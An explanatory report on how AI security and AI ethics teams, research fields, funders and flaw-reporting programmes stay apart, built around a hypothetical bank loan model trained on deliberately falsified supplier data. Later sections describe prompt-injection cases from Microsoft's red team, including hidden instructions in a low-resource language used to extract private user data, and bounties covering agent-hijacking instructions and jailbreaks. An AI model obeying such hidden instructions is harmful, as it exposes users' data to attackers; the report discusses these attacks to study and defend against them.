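Ethics teams often depend on other teams' budgets. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies of people who do this work in companies. More than 120 of the studies mentioned that companies gave it lower priority than other AI development. Staff often had to fit their checks into timetables and budgets set by product teams, which left time only for superficial tests. The review counts privacy and security as part of responsible AI, so it doesn't compare ethics teams with security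 teams. It also relies mostly on the staff's own accounts, which may overstate how short of money they are.

For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics* (2023), Ali, Christin and colleagues interviewed 25 people, nearly all of whom did or had done ethics work at technology companies. When a model had learned from poor data, an ethics employee who needed money to collect new data or relabel the old would try to persuade the product team to pay. A director at a large company said he had never needed to consult its fairness team, although academics had repeatedly criticised his part of the company for racial bias in its algorithms.

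In the IAPP figures, 71% of the organisations that had put security in charge of AI governance spent less than $100,000 a year on it, compared with 61% of those that had put ethics and compliance in charge. So the figures don't suggest that security has more money for AI governance than ethics does, though security departments may have other budgets to draw on. In a 2026 survey by ISACA, an association for people who audit and manage IT, half of the privacy professionals expected their budget to shrink within a year, and 22% expected it to grow.

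### Training and careers

People who do ethics work come from many professions. Rakova and colleagues (2020), in *Where Responsible AI meets Reality*, interviewed 26 of them at 19 organisations in late 2019. Ten had studied social science, eight computer science, seven law and policy, and one economics. A group this mixed can spot many kinds of harm, but few of its members are likely to know how to recognise a poisoned dataset.

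The security team may not know either. Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Adversarial Machine Learning – Industry Perspectives*, spoke to 28 organisations and found that most lacked the tools to prevent, detect or respond to attacks on their models. *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (2026) still cites that finding, along with a later study in which 72 people who build models showed little awareness of such threats. The growing number of heads of AI security suggests that large companies have noticed the problem, but those earlier studies help explain how an ordinary security department could overlook false borrower records. Universities also teach the two subjects mostly separately.

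Career incentives separate the teams further. Eleven of the 26 people Rakova and colleagues interviewed volunteered for ethics work on top of their official jobs, and many volunteers had trouble getting credit for it in performance reviews. Ali and colleagues found that companies promoted people for meeting launch dates and improving measures such as revenue or monthly users, so delaying a launch to look into an ethical problem was risky for an engineer. One interviewee, Dave, started the ethics work at his company and later left, partly because he expected to become the whistle-blower, without protection, if something went wrong.

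Some of this has improved. Deng and colleagues report that dedicated jobs became more common from about 2023, and that a few companies now count good documentation of AI models in staff performance targets. But they also find that these jobs are often insecure, that engineers struggle to explain fairness test results to managers, and that people trained in law or ethics struggle to turn policies into instructions engineers can follow.

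Ambitious security managers have a good reason to learn about compliance, but a much weaker one to learn about fairness. Artico's Steve Martano says AI is creating a premium for leaders who combine technical security with risk and compliance, and deputy CISOs at the largest companies earn $350,000 on average (Coker). Coker gives no pay figures for ethics staff to compare.

### What a company can count

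If thieves copy 20,000 customer records from the bank, the bank can count the records, the letters it has to send, the hours its staff spend on repairs and the customers who leave. The poisoned loan model described earlier refused 40 more people from group B, all of whom would have repaid. If the bank makes £600 on a typical loan, it lost £24,000. The bigger loss fell on the 40 applicants, who may have paid more for credit elsewhere or gone without a car they needed for work, but the bank's accounts don't include their losses.

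A majority of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees named the lack of suitable measures among their biggest difficulties. In the IAPP survey, 61% named it as a challenge in reporting on AI governance, making it the most common answer. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees had interned at a company that made its money from users' attention. His team had to show that the company would lose more by leaving a harmful feature alone than by limiting it, but he never saw anyone produce strong enough evidence.

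Companies can measure unfairness, and calculating the approval gap takes only a simple subtraction. But there is no agreed point at which the gap becomes unacceptable, and no agreed price for it. When ethics staff gave engineers software for testing fairness, the engineers asked whether they had to score 80% or 85%, and often there was no answer. By contrast, everyone agrees that the right number of stolen records is zero.

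Still, security is harder to measure than this contrast suggests. The bank can count only the breaches it discovers, so a year with few recorded breaches may mean good defences or poor detection. The interviews show that ethics staff lack convincing numbers, but security staff may lack them too.

### Laws that start a clock

In 2023 the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates listed companies, adopted rules that gave a company four business days to report a cybersecurity incident once it had decided that the incident was material, meaning important to investors. In a survey by the technology company Fastly, 93% of organisations had changed their policies in the previous year because of worries about the personal liability of the chief information security officer (CISO), and 41% had given the CISO a bigger part in board-level strategic decisions, according to Security Magazine's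 *36% of organizations have outlined roles within cybersecurity teams* (2025). Fastly sells security services, so it has reason to stress the danger, but the direction of the change is believable.

Unfair lending is also illegal in many countries, but a breach law can set a reporting deadline that starts when the company learns of an incident, whereas a discrimination case often begins only after someone complains or a regulator examines the bank's lending. A refused applicant rarely knows how the bank treated anyone else. The bank's lawyers will therefore want to hear about a breach within hours, but they may not hear about a growing gap in approval rates between groups for months.

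Legal duties also affect which ethical risks get attention. Deng and colleagues' review includes four surveys that asked practitioners to rank their concerns. Privacy came first in all four, and the reviewers think existing privacy law is a large part of the reason. Fairness ranked high in two of the surveys and lower in the other two. Practitioners also say the threat of regulation is one of their best arguments for getting resources.

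A legal duty alone may produce little more than paperwork. Studies of finance, recruitment and healthcare, where discrimination law already applies, found companies that formally required fairness testing but seldom supported it properly or assigned anyone with the skills to do it. Lenders may also face limits on collecting data about race or sex, which makes gaps in approval rates between these groups harder to detect.

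### Reorganisations and layoffs

When no procedure requires the two teams to consult each other, cooperation depends on people who know each other, and companies keep moving those people. One former intern interviewed by Ali and colleagues had three bosses in three months. He couldn't find out what earlier projects had tried, so he risked repeating them. Ethics staff told the researchers that they relied on allies in product teams. Winning those allies over took time and tact, and a reorganisation could quickly undo that work.

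Layoffs can eliminate most or all of an ethics team. Twitter dismissed nearly all of its machine learning ethics team in November 2022, during the mass layoffs that followed Elon Musk's takeover. Early in 2023 Microsoft dismissed its ethics and society team, which had helped product designers apply the company's principles, though it kept a separate Office of Responsible AI. These cases show how little protection such a team may have, but they don't prove that executives singled out ethics, because both companies were cutting thousands of other jobs. Several of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees also left their organisations within about a year of the interviews, though the study doesn't give the reasons.

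Privacy teams are shrinking too. The median team in ISACA's *State of Privacy 2026* had five people, down from eight a year earlier. In security, Infosecurity Magazine reported in October 2026 that US job advertisements had fallen by 26% to a four-year low. When both teams shrink, each has a stronger reason to leave a case to the other if it's unclear who is responsible.

Most of these accounts come from people who agreed to talk. Ali and colleagues approached more than 150 people for their 25 interviews, and many refused because of confidentiality agreements or legal advice. People who felt strongly about their treatment may have been more willing to take part, or the worst treated may have been too worried to do so. The interviews are good evidence that these problems exist, but not of how common they are.

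### Red teams in China

Testers who work on both kinds of risk face their own problems. Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people in China who red-teamed generative AI or worked closely with people who did. Some tested chatbots for racial and religious bias, and others simulated hackers. Ren and colleagues didn't study the split between security and ethics teams, so their findings apply to it only indirectly.

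Interviewees described resistance to bad news. Eleven said testing started only after developers had built the system, when a serious fault would be expensive to fix. On the fifth day of an exercise, one tester's boss hinted that the testers should let the defenders, known as the "blue team", win. Another tester broke into a weather forecasting system and exposed a flaw that the defenders couldn't repair. Managers were furious and ordered the attacks to stop.

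Ren and colleagues also describe inertia, in which testers grow too familiar with the people whose work they test. One interviewee said that testers who knew how the developers had trained a model tended to look for faults where the developers had already built defences. In another case, a manager assumed the engineers would have fixed any attack already described online and told testers to avoid those attacks, so nobody checked whether they had.

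A third problem was settling for the legal minimum. One engineer told Ren and colleagues that her company was content to rank second worst in its industry on AI safety compliance, because regulators would then probably leave it alone.

These findings should worry both sides of the debate, because developers may ignore reports from testers who work far from them, while testers who work close to developers may stop finding problems. A joint team, such as Microsoft's red team, would face the same pressure if it started work a week before launch. However, the sample is small, more than half of the interviewees had under a year's experience, and several were university researchers.

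### One poisoned file at the bank

In the earlier example, a dishonest employee at the data supplier adds false defaults to the records of people in group B. The altered file then moves through the bank.

1. The security team reviews the supplier's encryption and passwords, and confirms that the file arrived exactly as the supplier sent it. It did, because the employee changed the records beforehand.
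2. Developers retrain the loan model. Its accuracy falls by 4 points on older test records, and they put this down to changes in the economy.
3. A month later the ethics team notices that the approval gap has grown from 6 points to 26. It asks the developers why. They answer that group B has more defaults in the new data, which is true.
4. The ethics team wonders whether the data is reliable, but sees that security approved the supplier.
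5. The security team hears about the fairness review. It has no alarm, no intruder and no stolen data, so it leaves the matter to the ethics team.

The security team checked whether anyone had altered the file on its way to the bank, and the ethics team checked whether the model treated the groups differently. Neither team was careless, but nobody was responsible for checking whether the records were true. An interviewee of Rakova and colleagues used the question "Whose job is this?" to sum up the same difficulty, which they had met when raising fairness at work.

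Someone could do the missing check by comparing a random sample of 50 of group B's records with the original lenders' files, which might take only a week. If one in ten of the group's records is false, the sample will include at least one false record about 199 times in 200. But the work falls in neither team's budget and counts towards nobody's targets, and no law sets a deadline for it. The analyst who used to ring a friend in security about such things moved to another department in the spring.

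### The comparison that would settle it

This account is plausible, but it doesn't show that separation causes companies to miss harms. Researchers would have to compare companies to show that, and almost none have. Of the 161 studies in Deng and colleagues' review, 106 used interviews and only two were controlled experiments.

Respondents to the IAPP survey were more likely to feel confident about complying with the EU's AI Act when ethics and compliance (74%) or privacy (67%) was in charge than when IT was (36%). Sentinella and colleagues conclude that the first two departments are probably better choices to lead than IT. But the survey measured confidence, not performance, and the companies with ethics departments were also unusually large.

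A better study would compare companies of similar size that use AI for similar things, such as banks that lend to the public, and sort them by how closely their teams work together, from no contact to a shared record, a joint review or a single owner. Outside testers could plant the same problems in a test copy of each company's system, including a poisoned file like the one above, and record whether anyone found them, how long it took and who acted. Counting reported harms would be misleading, because a company that joins its teams may report more of them just by looking harder.

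The study would need to be large. Suppose separate teams catch the poisoned file at 60% of companies and joint teams at 80%. With 20 companies in each group, that difference could easily arise by chance. Researchers would need about 80 in each group to have a good chance of detecting it. They would also have to account for how well each company is run, because well-run companies may be more likely to combine their teams and would probably have caught more problems anyway.

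Researchers could use reorganisations to estimate the effect of joining the two teams, by testing the same companies before and after the change, alongside others that did not reorganise. If the companies that joined their teams went from missing 10 planted problems to missing 6, while the rest went from 10 to 8, joining would account for roughly 2 of the 4 extra problems found.

The most useful result would come from comparing companies that have merged their teams with those in the middle, whose separate teams share a record. If the separate teams caught as many problems as the merged ones, poor communication would be to blame, and the bank could keep both sets of specialists where they are. If they still missed more, the case for a single owner would be much stronger.

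## How research, funding and flaw reporting keep the fields apart

A company that wants its security and ethics teams to cooperate has to hire them from research communities that may seldom work together. Two large studies have tried to measure the gap between such communities. Both compare AI safety with AI ethics, and neither treats security as a separate field, so they provide only indirect evidence about the bank's two teams.

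### Who writes papers with whom

Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, started with 102,329 papers from twelve conferences held between 2020 and 2025. They kept those that contained at least one of 114 safety terms or 102 ethics terms, then used a language model to discard any that were mainly about something else. This left 6,442 papers. They classed papers with only safety terms as safety, those with only ethics terms as ethics, and the 9.5% with both as mixed. They sorted authors the same way and linked any two who had written a paper together, leaving out people with only one paper in the collection.

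In the co-authorship data, 83.1% of co-author links stayed within one field. Safety researchers had 73.5% of their links with other safety researchers, and ethics researchers had 68.2% of theirs with other ethics researchers. These percentages fit together if, of every 1,000 links, about 469 join two safety researchers, 362 join two ethics researchers and 169 join one of each. If the same people had chosen co-authors without regard to field, roughly half of the links would still have stayed within a field. Researchers do prefer co-authors from their own field, but the strength of that preference should be judged against this baseline of about 50%.

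The arithmetic does not allow for mixed authors as a third group, although they made up 51% of the people in the network. Roytburg and Miller almost certainly either left them out or assigned each of them to a side. If mixed authors were left out, the 83.1% covers only specialists, not the half of regular authors who have published on both subjects.

Some of the other results are weaker than they first appear. The best-connected 1% of authors lie on 58.0% of the shortest routes between the two fields, which Roytburg and Miller take as a sign that contact depends on a few people. But when they shuffled the labels at random among the authors, the figure was still 52.9%, so most of the concentration probably comes from the very prolific authors found in any such network. They also found that ethics researchers were slightly better connected to safety researchers than to one another, as measured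 by the share of pairs who could reach each other through a chain of at most five links. That share was 16.9% across the two fields, 15.0% within ethics and 23.6% within safety.

The word lists make the study hard to apply to security. Jailbreaking, prompt injection and red teaming are on the safety list, while data privacy and surveillance are on the ethics list. A paper on racial bias in jailbreaking defences would count as a link between safety and ethics, though it also connects security with ethics. A paper on threats to data privacy from prompt injection would count as a link too, though many security researchers would consider it ordinary security work. Only one of the twelve conferences specialises in secure machine learning, and it supplied 112 of the 6,442 papers.

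### Papers that discuss the other field

People can read each other's work without writing papers together, so Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, looked at what papers contain. They collected 1,775 papers from the two main AI ethics conferences and 1,780 safety papers from an earlier collection and from 35 laboratories and individual researchers. A language model gave each paper two scores from 1 to 4, one for how seriously the paper discussed the other field's positions and one for how far it combined the two fields' ideas.

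Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh counted scores of 1 and 2 as low, and classed papers with two low scores as "disengaged". These made up 95.4% of the papers. Of the remaining 163, 72 combined ideas from both fields without discussing the other side's positions, and 32 discussed those positions mainly to oppose them. The other 59 constructively combined ideas from both fields and discussed the other side's positions, which Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh call "critical bridging".

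A low score doesn't require a refusal to talk, although the word "disengaged" suggests one. Someone who improves a test for biased hiring has little reason to discuss whether future AI might escape human control. A quarter of the ethics papers and 40% of the safety papers referred to the other field, though usually in passing.

The scores are also somewhat uncertain. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh scored 272 papers themselves, and at first their scores matched the model's only moderately. Agreement improved after they read the model's explanations and changed some of their scores, so the final figure isn't an independent check. Only 100 of those papers came from the roughly 3,370 in the disengaged group. A sample of that size could miss an error rate of 2%, which would put about 67 engaged papers in the wrong group, more than the total number of bridging papers they found.

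Their result on robustness is the most relevant to security. About 20% of the disengaged papers deal with making models robust, including against attack. At that rate, about 12 of the 59 bridging papers would do so, but none does. Some research does connect the subjects. For example, Duddu and colleagues tested how defences against attack affect fairness. But a paper can do that without discussing safety and ethics as fields, which is what earns a high score.

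### What separate communities protect

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think merging the two communities may be neither feasible nor desirable, because separate groups can pursue independent lines of inquiry that a forced synthesis would dilute. Open confrontation can also be useful because it can reveal whose evidence people treat as authoritative. Researchers who stay out of the quarrel may protect their funding from political disputes and continue their work.

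Suppose a university sets up a joint group to study the bank's loan model. Its security members ask how to stop applicants from gaming the postcode field, while an ethics researcher might ask whether the bank should use postcodes at all. If its grant is for protecting the model, the group may never get to the ethics researcher's question, but someone outside the group could spend three years on it.

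When the fields work separately, neither takes responsibility for some problems, and one may reinvent methods the other already has. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh propose that the fields work together on particular problems, such as how safeguards conflict and who bears the resulting harm. Roytburg and Miller suggest tests that require a model to resist jailbreaking and treat groups fairly at the same time. Such a test would have revealed the trade-off between the bank's Model A and Model B, one of which was easier to attack and the other worse for minority applicants. Neither study shows that joint research produces better results than separate research.

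### What funders leave out

Funding also affects what researchers study. In 2023 the US National Science Foundation (NSF), which funds much of the country's academic research, offered $20 million for work on safe AI systems, in partnership with the philanthropic organisations Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures. The call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, listed finance, healthcare and criminal justice among the areas of use, but stated that "research on securing learning-enabled systems against adversaries is not in scope". A university could therefore have applied for up to $1.5 million to study how a loan model behaves in a recession, but not how it behaves after a supplier poisons its data. The call didn't exclude work on discrimination, but its examples of safety concerned other problems, such as robustness, rare events and human error.

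DARPA, the US military's research agency, was already funding the work that NSF excluded. When DARPA (2019) announced a programme called GARD, it described attacks that deceive AI as an "acute safety challenge", whereas NSF later left such attacks out of "safety". GARD sought defences that would work against broad categories of attack, and its researchers released free tools for testing those defences, according to DARPA's *GARD*.

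Qi and colleagues cite the two programmes as a sign that funders distinguish safety from security. The programmes are good evidence of that distinction, but weaker evidence that NSF neglected security, because it also funded cybersecurity research through other programmes and may just have wanted to avoid paying for the same work twice. Still, a team that wanted to study accidents and attacks in one project would have had trouble fitting it into this call.

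That boundary has since moved. In June 2026 DARPA published *AI Forge*, the research agenda for a joint programme with NSF and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, formerly the US AI Safety Institute. The agenda sets 15 challenges, five each on understanding how models work, keeping them under control and defending them from attack. One challenge includes finding ways to tell harmless changes in data from false data that an attacker has added. The bank's developers needed such a method when they blamed the economy for the poisoned model's lower accuracy.

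None of the 15 challenges is about fairness or discrimination, though the agenda does mention privacy and asks for ways to stop AI agents from leaking sensitive data. The omission is unsurprising, since the programme serves national security and DARPA drew on a workshop with AI companies and defence and intelligence agencies. Other funders may support work on fairness and discrimination. But a programme can bring safety and security together and still leave ethics separate. A list for the programme's second cycle, on a website run by GovSignals, adds a heading for "AI assurance", which concerns whether people can justifiably keep trusting a system as conditions change. It is too early to judge results. In an undated count, GovSignals' *About AI Forge* gives 129 participating institutions but no active projects.

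### From discovery to disclosure

Outsiders find many of the flaws in software, and large companies have procedures for hearing from them. Some pay for useful reports, an arrangement known as a bug bounty. A report usually goes through five steps:

1. Finding: a researcher makes the fault happen and writes down how to repeat it.
2. Intake: the researcher sends the report to the company, whose rules determine which kinds of fault it accepts.
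3. Triage: staff repeat the fault, check whether anyone has reported it before, judge how serious it is and give it to a team.
4. Repair: the team fixes the fault and tests the fix.
5. Disclosure: the company or the researcher tells other people, normally after the repair, so that users and other developers can check their own systems.

These steps work well for a fault that lets anyone read a stranger's account, but badly for unfairness. Suppose the bank's chatbot discourages customers from applying for a loan in 8% of conversations if their names suggest one ethnic group, and in 5% if their names suggest another. No single conversation would demonstrate the fault, so the researcher would need about 1,000 with each set of names to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The bank might mistake that much traffic for an attack and block it. If a report did reach the triage staff, they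 would have no agreed way to rate a gap of 3 percentage points, and the repair might involve retraining the model.

### What the companies pay for

In March 2026, OpenAI opened a bounty for safety problems that are not security vulnerabilities (OpenAI, 2026). It runs alongside the company's security bounty, and the two teams can pass reports to each other. A researcher can earn a reward for hidden instructions that take over a user's AI agent, if the attack works at least half the time. Jailbreaks don't qualify, nor do other ways around the content rules that have no demonstrable effect on safety or abuse, such as getting the model to use rude language.

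OpenAI's rules don't mention bias, but OpenAI considers reports case by case when a flaw leads directly to user harm and has "actionable, discrete remediation steps". A report of biased output might qualify under this clause. The 3-point difference in the bank's chatbot would probably fail the second condition, because nobody could name a discrete step that would remove it.

OpenAI does pay for some jailbreaks privately. In July it doubled the reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that defeats a whole set of biological safety questions (OpenAI, 2026). It can do this because it has a specific harm in mind and a fixed test for it. A company could do the same for discrimination by publishing matched loan questions and paying anyone who found a gap above a stated size. Twitter tried something similar in 2021, when its ethics team offered prizes for finding bias in its photo-cropping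 software.

Google's AI bounty, announced in October 2025, joins abuse and security more closely. A single panel reviews the reports and pays the highest reward available under either heading, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. But the programme excludes jailbreaks, prompt injections and "alignment issues", as SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program* reports, and Google asks people to report content problems through the product's feedback function. That function is much less suitable for reporting a pattern that shows up only across 2,000 conversations than for reporting a single offensive reply.

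A year into an earlier version of the programme, *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* gave two reasons for Google's position on jailbreaks. A jailbreak usually affects only the user's own session, which makes its impact hard to assess. It is also difficult to decide whether two jailbreaks are the same flaw, which matters because Google pays only the first person to report one. Only the second reason applies to a biased loan model. Its victims are people other than the user, but two researchers who each found a gap in outcomes using different names might have found one fault or two.

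Microsoft's 2023 severity scale for AI vulnerabilities covered attacks that manipulate a model's answers, tamper with the model or extract hidden information. It had no category for a model that treats groups unequally in ordinary use.

### Shane Jones and Copilot Designer

Shane Jones, a software engineering manager at Microsoft, tried for months to report both security and ethical problems with the company's image generator, Copilot Designer, though testing it wasn't part of his job. In December 2023 he told Microsoft that he had found a way around the safeguards of DALL-E 3, the OpenAI model behind the generator. Microsoft referred him to OpenAI. He then published an open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the model. He says Microsoft's lawyers told him to take the letter down. In January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and to the attorney general of Washington state. Microsoft and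 OpenAI said that they had investigated and that his technique did not get past their safety filters.

In March he wrote to Microsoft's board and to the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency. This time he concentrated on how the generator handled ordinary requests, writing that it tended to add sexualised pictures of women even when the request had nothing to do with sex, such as one for a car accident. He wanted Microsoft to withdraw the product until it had better safeguards, and to stop presenting the app as suitable for all ages. Microsoft answered that it was committed to addressing employees' concerns and had recommended that he use its internal reporting channels. Soon afterwards it blocked some of the words he had tested.

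Jones's report ran into trouble at intake because one company sold the product and another had made the model. At triage, the companies asked whether his technique defeated the filters. That is a security question, and they may have answered it correctly, but the answer couldn't settle the complaint about the car accident, which involved no technique. Blocking particular words was a quick repair, but if the model associates women with sex, other words may produce the same pictures. Jones handled the disclosure himself.

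Much of this account comes from Jones. Microsoft's internal records might show that staff were already working on the images before March. They might also show whether anyone responsible for ethics saw his first report.

### A common channel for AI flaws

*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) proposes that researchers use a standard report form and follow agreed rules. In return, developers would accept reports of many kinds of flaws, not just security vulnerabilities, and would promise not to take legal action against people who report in good faith. A shared centre would pass each report to every organisation the flaw might affect. Under this system, Jones would not have had to work out whether his complaint belonged to Microsoft or OpenAI. If someone found that the bank's chatbot was biased, other banks that had built on the same language model could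 also hear about it.

OpenAI's safety bounty resembles one part of this proposal because it accepts reports of more than security flaws. The announcement doesn't mention Longpre and colleagues, so it isn't evidence that they influenced OpenAI. It describes OpenAI's teams passing reports to each other, but not to other developers.

Even with a common channel, someone would still have to decide which differences between groups count as flaws. The form could make that easier by including fields for the groups compared, the number of trials and the size of the difference. Triage staff could then at least tell a real pattern from a chance result in a few conversations.

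### Measuring the gap directly

A study of the gap between security and ethics would have to label security, safety and ethics papers separately. It would include the main security conferences as well as the ethics ones, and put privacy in a separate group, since researchers in both fields consider it theirs. Researchers should repeat the count with several word lists, because moving "jailbreaking" from safety to security might change the result. They should also compare the number of papers written jointly across the fields with the number expected by chance. Counting citations would show whether people who never write together still use each other's work.

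For funding, they could read a sample of grant applications, both successful and rejected, and count those that would test both an attack and its effects on different groups. If few researchers apply to do such work, the separation starts with them or with the wording of the calls for proposals. If many apply and few succeed, the reviewers are the likelier cause.

To study flaw reporting, researchers could ask companies to take part in a test. Suppose false records have taught a loan model to refuse good borrowers from one town. Half of the companies would receive a report that someone can tamper with the training data, and the other half would receive a report, with the same evidence, that the model treats people from the town unfairly. The researchers would record how many companies accepted each version, how many days the report took to reach someone who could check the borrower records,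 and whether that person found the false ones.

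## What joint rules and joint teams have achieved

The European Union's AI Act requires companies to consider both attacks and unfair treatment when they manage the risks of AI systems that the law classes as high-risk. Nobody can yet tell how well this works, because these duties haven't started. In July 2026 the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, education and access to essential services, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. These dates come from *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, published by the Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank.

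### Three duties for the bank

If the bank lent in the EU and had built its loan model itself, it would have duties both as the model's provider (roughly, whoever develops a system and puts it into service under their own name) and as its deployer. Three of these duties matter most here.

The first is risk management. According to the European Commission's *Article 9* page, a provider must identify the known and reasonably foreseeable risks its system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights. The provider must consider both intended use and foreseeable misuse, and test the system against measures and thresholds chosen in advance. Fundamental rights include equal treatment, so an approval gap belongs in this process even if no attacker caused it.

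The bank would also have to make the model accurate, robust and secure. The European Commission's *Article 15* page lists data poisoning, misleading inputs and attacks on confidentiality among the threats to address where appropriate. If a system keeps learning in use, the same article requires its provider to limit the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which can happen without an attacker. The loan model could have this problem if it learned only from the people it had approved.

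As a deployer, the bank would have to assess the model's effect on fundamental rights before first using it. Most private companies are exempt from this duty, but Freshfields, a law firm, notes that it covers anyone who uses AI to judge creditworthiness. The European Commission's *Recital 96*, an explanatory passage in the Act, gives banks as an example. The European Commission's *Article 27* page requires the assessment to cover who is likely to be affected, what specific harm they could suffer, how people will oversee the system, and how the bank will handle harm and complaints. The list doesn't mention attackers, but the bank must consider information from the provider, so a warning about poisoned data could still reach the assessment.

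The closest link between security and ethics is in a paragraph of Article 9 that requires providers, when choosing their measures, to consider how the requirements for high-risk systems may affect one another. The bank, for example, would have to consider that the filter described earlier protected its loan model from poisoning but removed 30% of a minority group's records. The law requires an "appropriate balance" but doesn't define it. It also lets companies combine this work with risk procedures that other EU laws already require, and the Commission must publish guidance on doing so by August 2027. These articles don't require companies to merge their teams.

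Companies may not be ready to assess risks to people's rights. The EU's agency for fundamental rights (FRA, 2025) interviewed providers, deployers and experts, and found that many people who develop, sell or use high-risk AI don't know how to do this systematically. A bank could comply on paper by having its security team fill in a section on rights, even if nobody on the team understands the subject.

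The July amendments already let companies use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, to find and correct bias in any AI system where this is strictly necessary. Previously, they could do this only for high-risk systems. The bank's ethics team could use such data to measure gaps it couldn't otherwise see, but the security team would have another set of sensitive records to protect.

### Separate standards for the same system

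Technical standards turn these duties into procedures. Once the EU has formally cited a standard, a company that follows it is presumed to meet the matching legal requirements. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) lists separate drafts on risk management, cybersecurity and bias. Different working groups wrote the first two, and both were still drafts in late 2026. Germany's public comment period on the risk management draft ended only on 11 November, according to *AI Risk Management* (2026), a page from DIN, the German standards body.

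The two drafts fit together on risk management. The cybersecurity draft, *Cybersecurity specifications for AI Systems* (2026), gives methods for finding attacks and weaknesses, and the results can go into the system's overall risk process. It does not create a separate risk management system. It also states that cybersecurity measures don't replace the protection of fundamental rights.

But the drafts define risk differently. The cybersecurity draft defines a cybersecurity risk as a potential loss or disruption from an incident affecting an AI system, and a note connects this with harm to an organisation. The risk management draft, CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026), covers health, safety and fundamental rights, and is "not intended for managing risk faced by organizations". If the bank's security team recorded the poisoned loan data as "£24,000 in lost business", someone would have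 to rewrite the entry as 40 wrongful refusals before it made sense under the risk management draft.

The formal links between the drafts are also weak. A standard can make another document part of its own requirements by listing it as a "normative reference". *AI Agents Under EU Law*, published in April, reports that the risk management draft lists the bias standard as a normative reference. The May version of that draft lists only a document on logging, transparency and human oversight, and the cybersecurity draft lists none. A company could therefore comply fully with either draft without reading the other, although the law would still require it to meet both sets of duties.

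CEN-CENELEC also leave the hardest ethical decision to the provider, which must set objective criteria for acceptable risk without being told what levels are acceptable. One bank might tolerate an unexplained approval gap of 3 percentage points and another a gap of 10. Outside assessors may struggle to judge either choice. *AI Agents Under EU Law* cites an analysis in which the EU's Joint Research Centre found that no other product standards of this type had to incorporate fundamental rights.

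### The NIST framework and its revision

The NIST AI Risk Management Framework lists both security and fairness among the characteristics of trustworthy AI, so an organisation that works through the list has to consider both, but using the framework is voluntary.

Part of that list is now in doubt. In its July 2025 AI Action Plan, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from its *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), according to the framework's page. The instruction doesn't mention bias or discrimination, so NIST could follow it and still keep "fair with harmful bias managed" as a characteristic, but it could also interpret the instruction broadly and drop fairness.

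NIST opened the draft of version 2.0 for public comment on 9 December 2026. The draft keeps the four functions, but these can apply to any risk, so they are weak evidence of whether it still covers fairness. Comparing the characteristics and recommended actions in the two versions is a better check. If fairness has been removed, a company could follow the new framework completely without measuring an approval gap, though discrimination law would still apply to the company.

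NIST's other guidance keeps the subjects in separate but linked documents, which resembles a shared record more than a merger. The day before, NIST (2026) had published version 1.1 of its Privacy Framework, for use alongside its Cybersecurity Framework. The two share three functions (govern, identify and protect), so privacy and security teams could arrange their work under the same headings. A draft on cybersecurity and AI builds on both the Cybersecurity Framework and the AI framework, according to the National Law Review.

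### Audits under the White House accord

On 29 September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump. Reuters reported in December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

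These commitments don't settle whether the auditors will examine ethical harms. "Safety" might not include discrimination, and the companies are due to hire their auditors a month before the minimum standards are ready. An audit of internal controls usually checks whether a company follows its own procedures. If those procedures cover cyber-attacks and biological weapons but not unfair treatment, a company could pass even if its model treats people unfairly. The standards should therefore state which harms the controls must cover, and whether an auditor may test a model or only read documents about it.

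### Microsoft's red team

Microsoft's AI red team tests for both security and ethical risks. The company set it up in 2018 to look for ordinary security flaws and attacks on models. The team later did more work on what Microsoft calls responsible AI harms, such as hateful content, encouragement of self-harm and stereotyping. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes what the team learned from more than 80 operations up to October 2024.

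For every problem, the team records the system, the actor, the steps taken, the weakness and the impact. In one example, a scammer emails someone whose AI assistant summarises messages. The email contains a hidden instruction to display a malicious link. The scammer is the actor, the weakness is that the model can't reliably tell instructions from ordinary text, and the impact might be stolen data.

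The actor can also be someone with no bad intentions. In one operation, testers played distressed users, including one who had lost a loved one and one who talked about self-harm. In another, they asked an image generator for people such as "a secretary" and "a boss" without giving a gender. They ran each request 50 times and labelled the results by hand. Fifty images can reveal a strong stereotype but not a weak one. If 40 of the 50 showed a woman, the margin of error would be about 11 percentage points either way.

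Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when an ordinary user gets it by accident than when an attacker gets the same content on purpose. They complain that most AI safety research assumes an attacker. Their team began in security, so its concern for ordinary users is evidence against the strongest version of the fear that security will push ethics aside.

The recording method still uses security terms. The entry for the distressed user lists "Defense Evasion" as a tactic. This probably describes the testers, who were playing a role, but a hurried reader could conclude that a person in crisis had attacked the chatbot. An ethics team that borrowed the form would need different terms to describe ordinary use.

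One operation supports the idea that unequal treatment can create security risks. Testers wrote hidden instructions in a language with little training data to discover some of a system's internal functions. They then used more hidden instructions to run those functions and extract private user data. But when the team tested a Microsoft model, its English-only safety training carried over surprisingly well to Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. These languages have plenty of written material, so the result may not hold for a language with less, such as Somali.

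### Faults found and harm prevented

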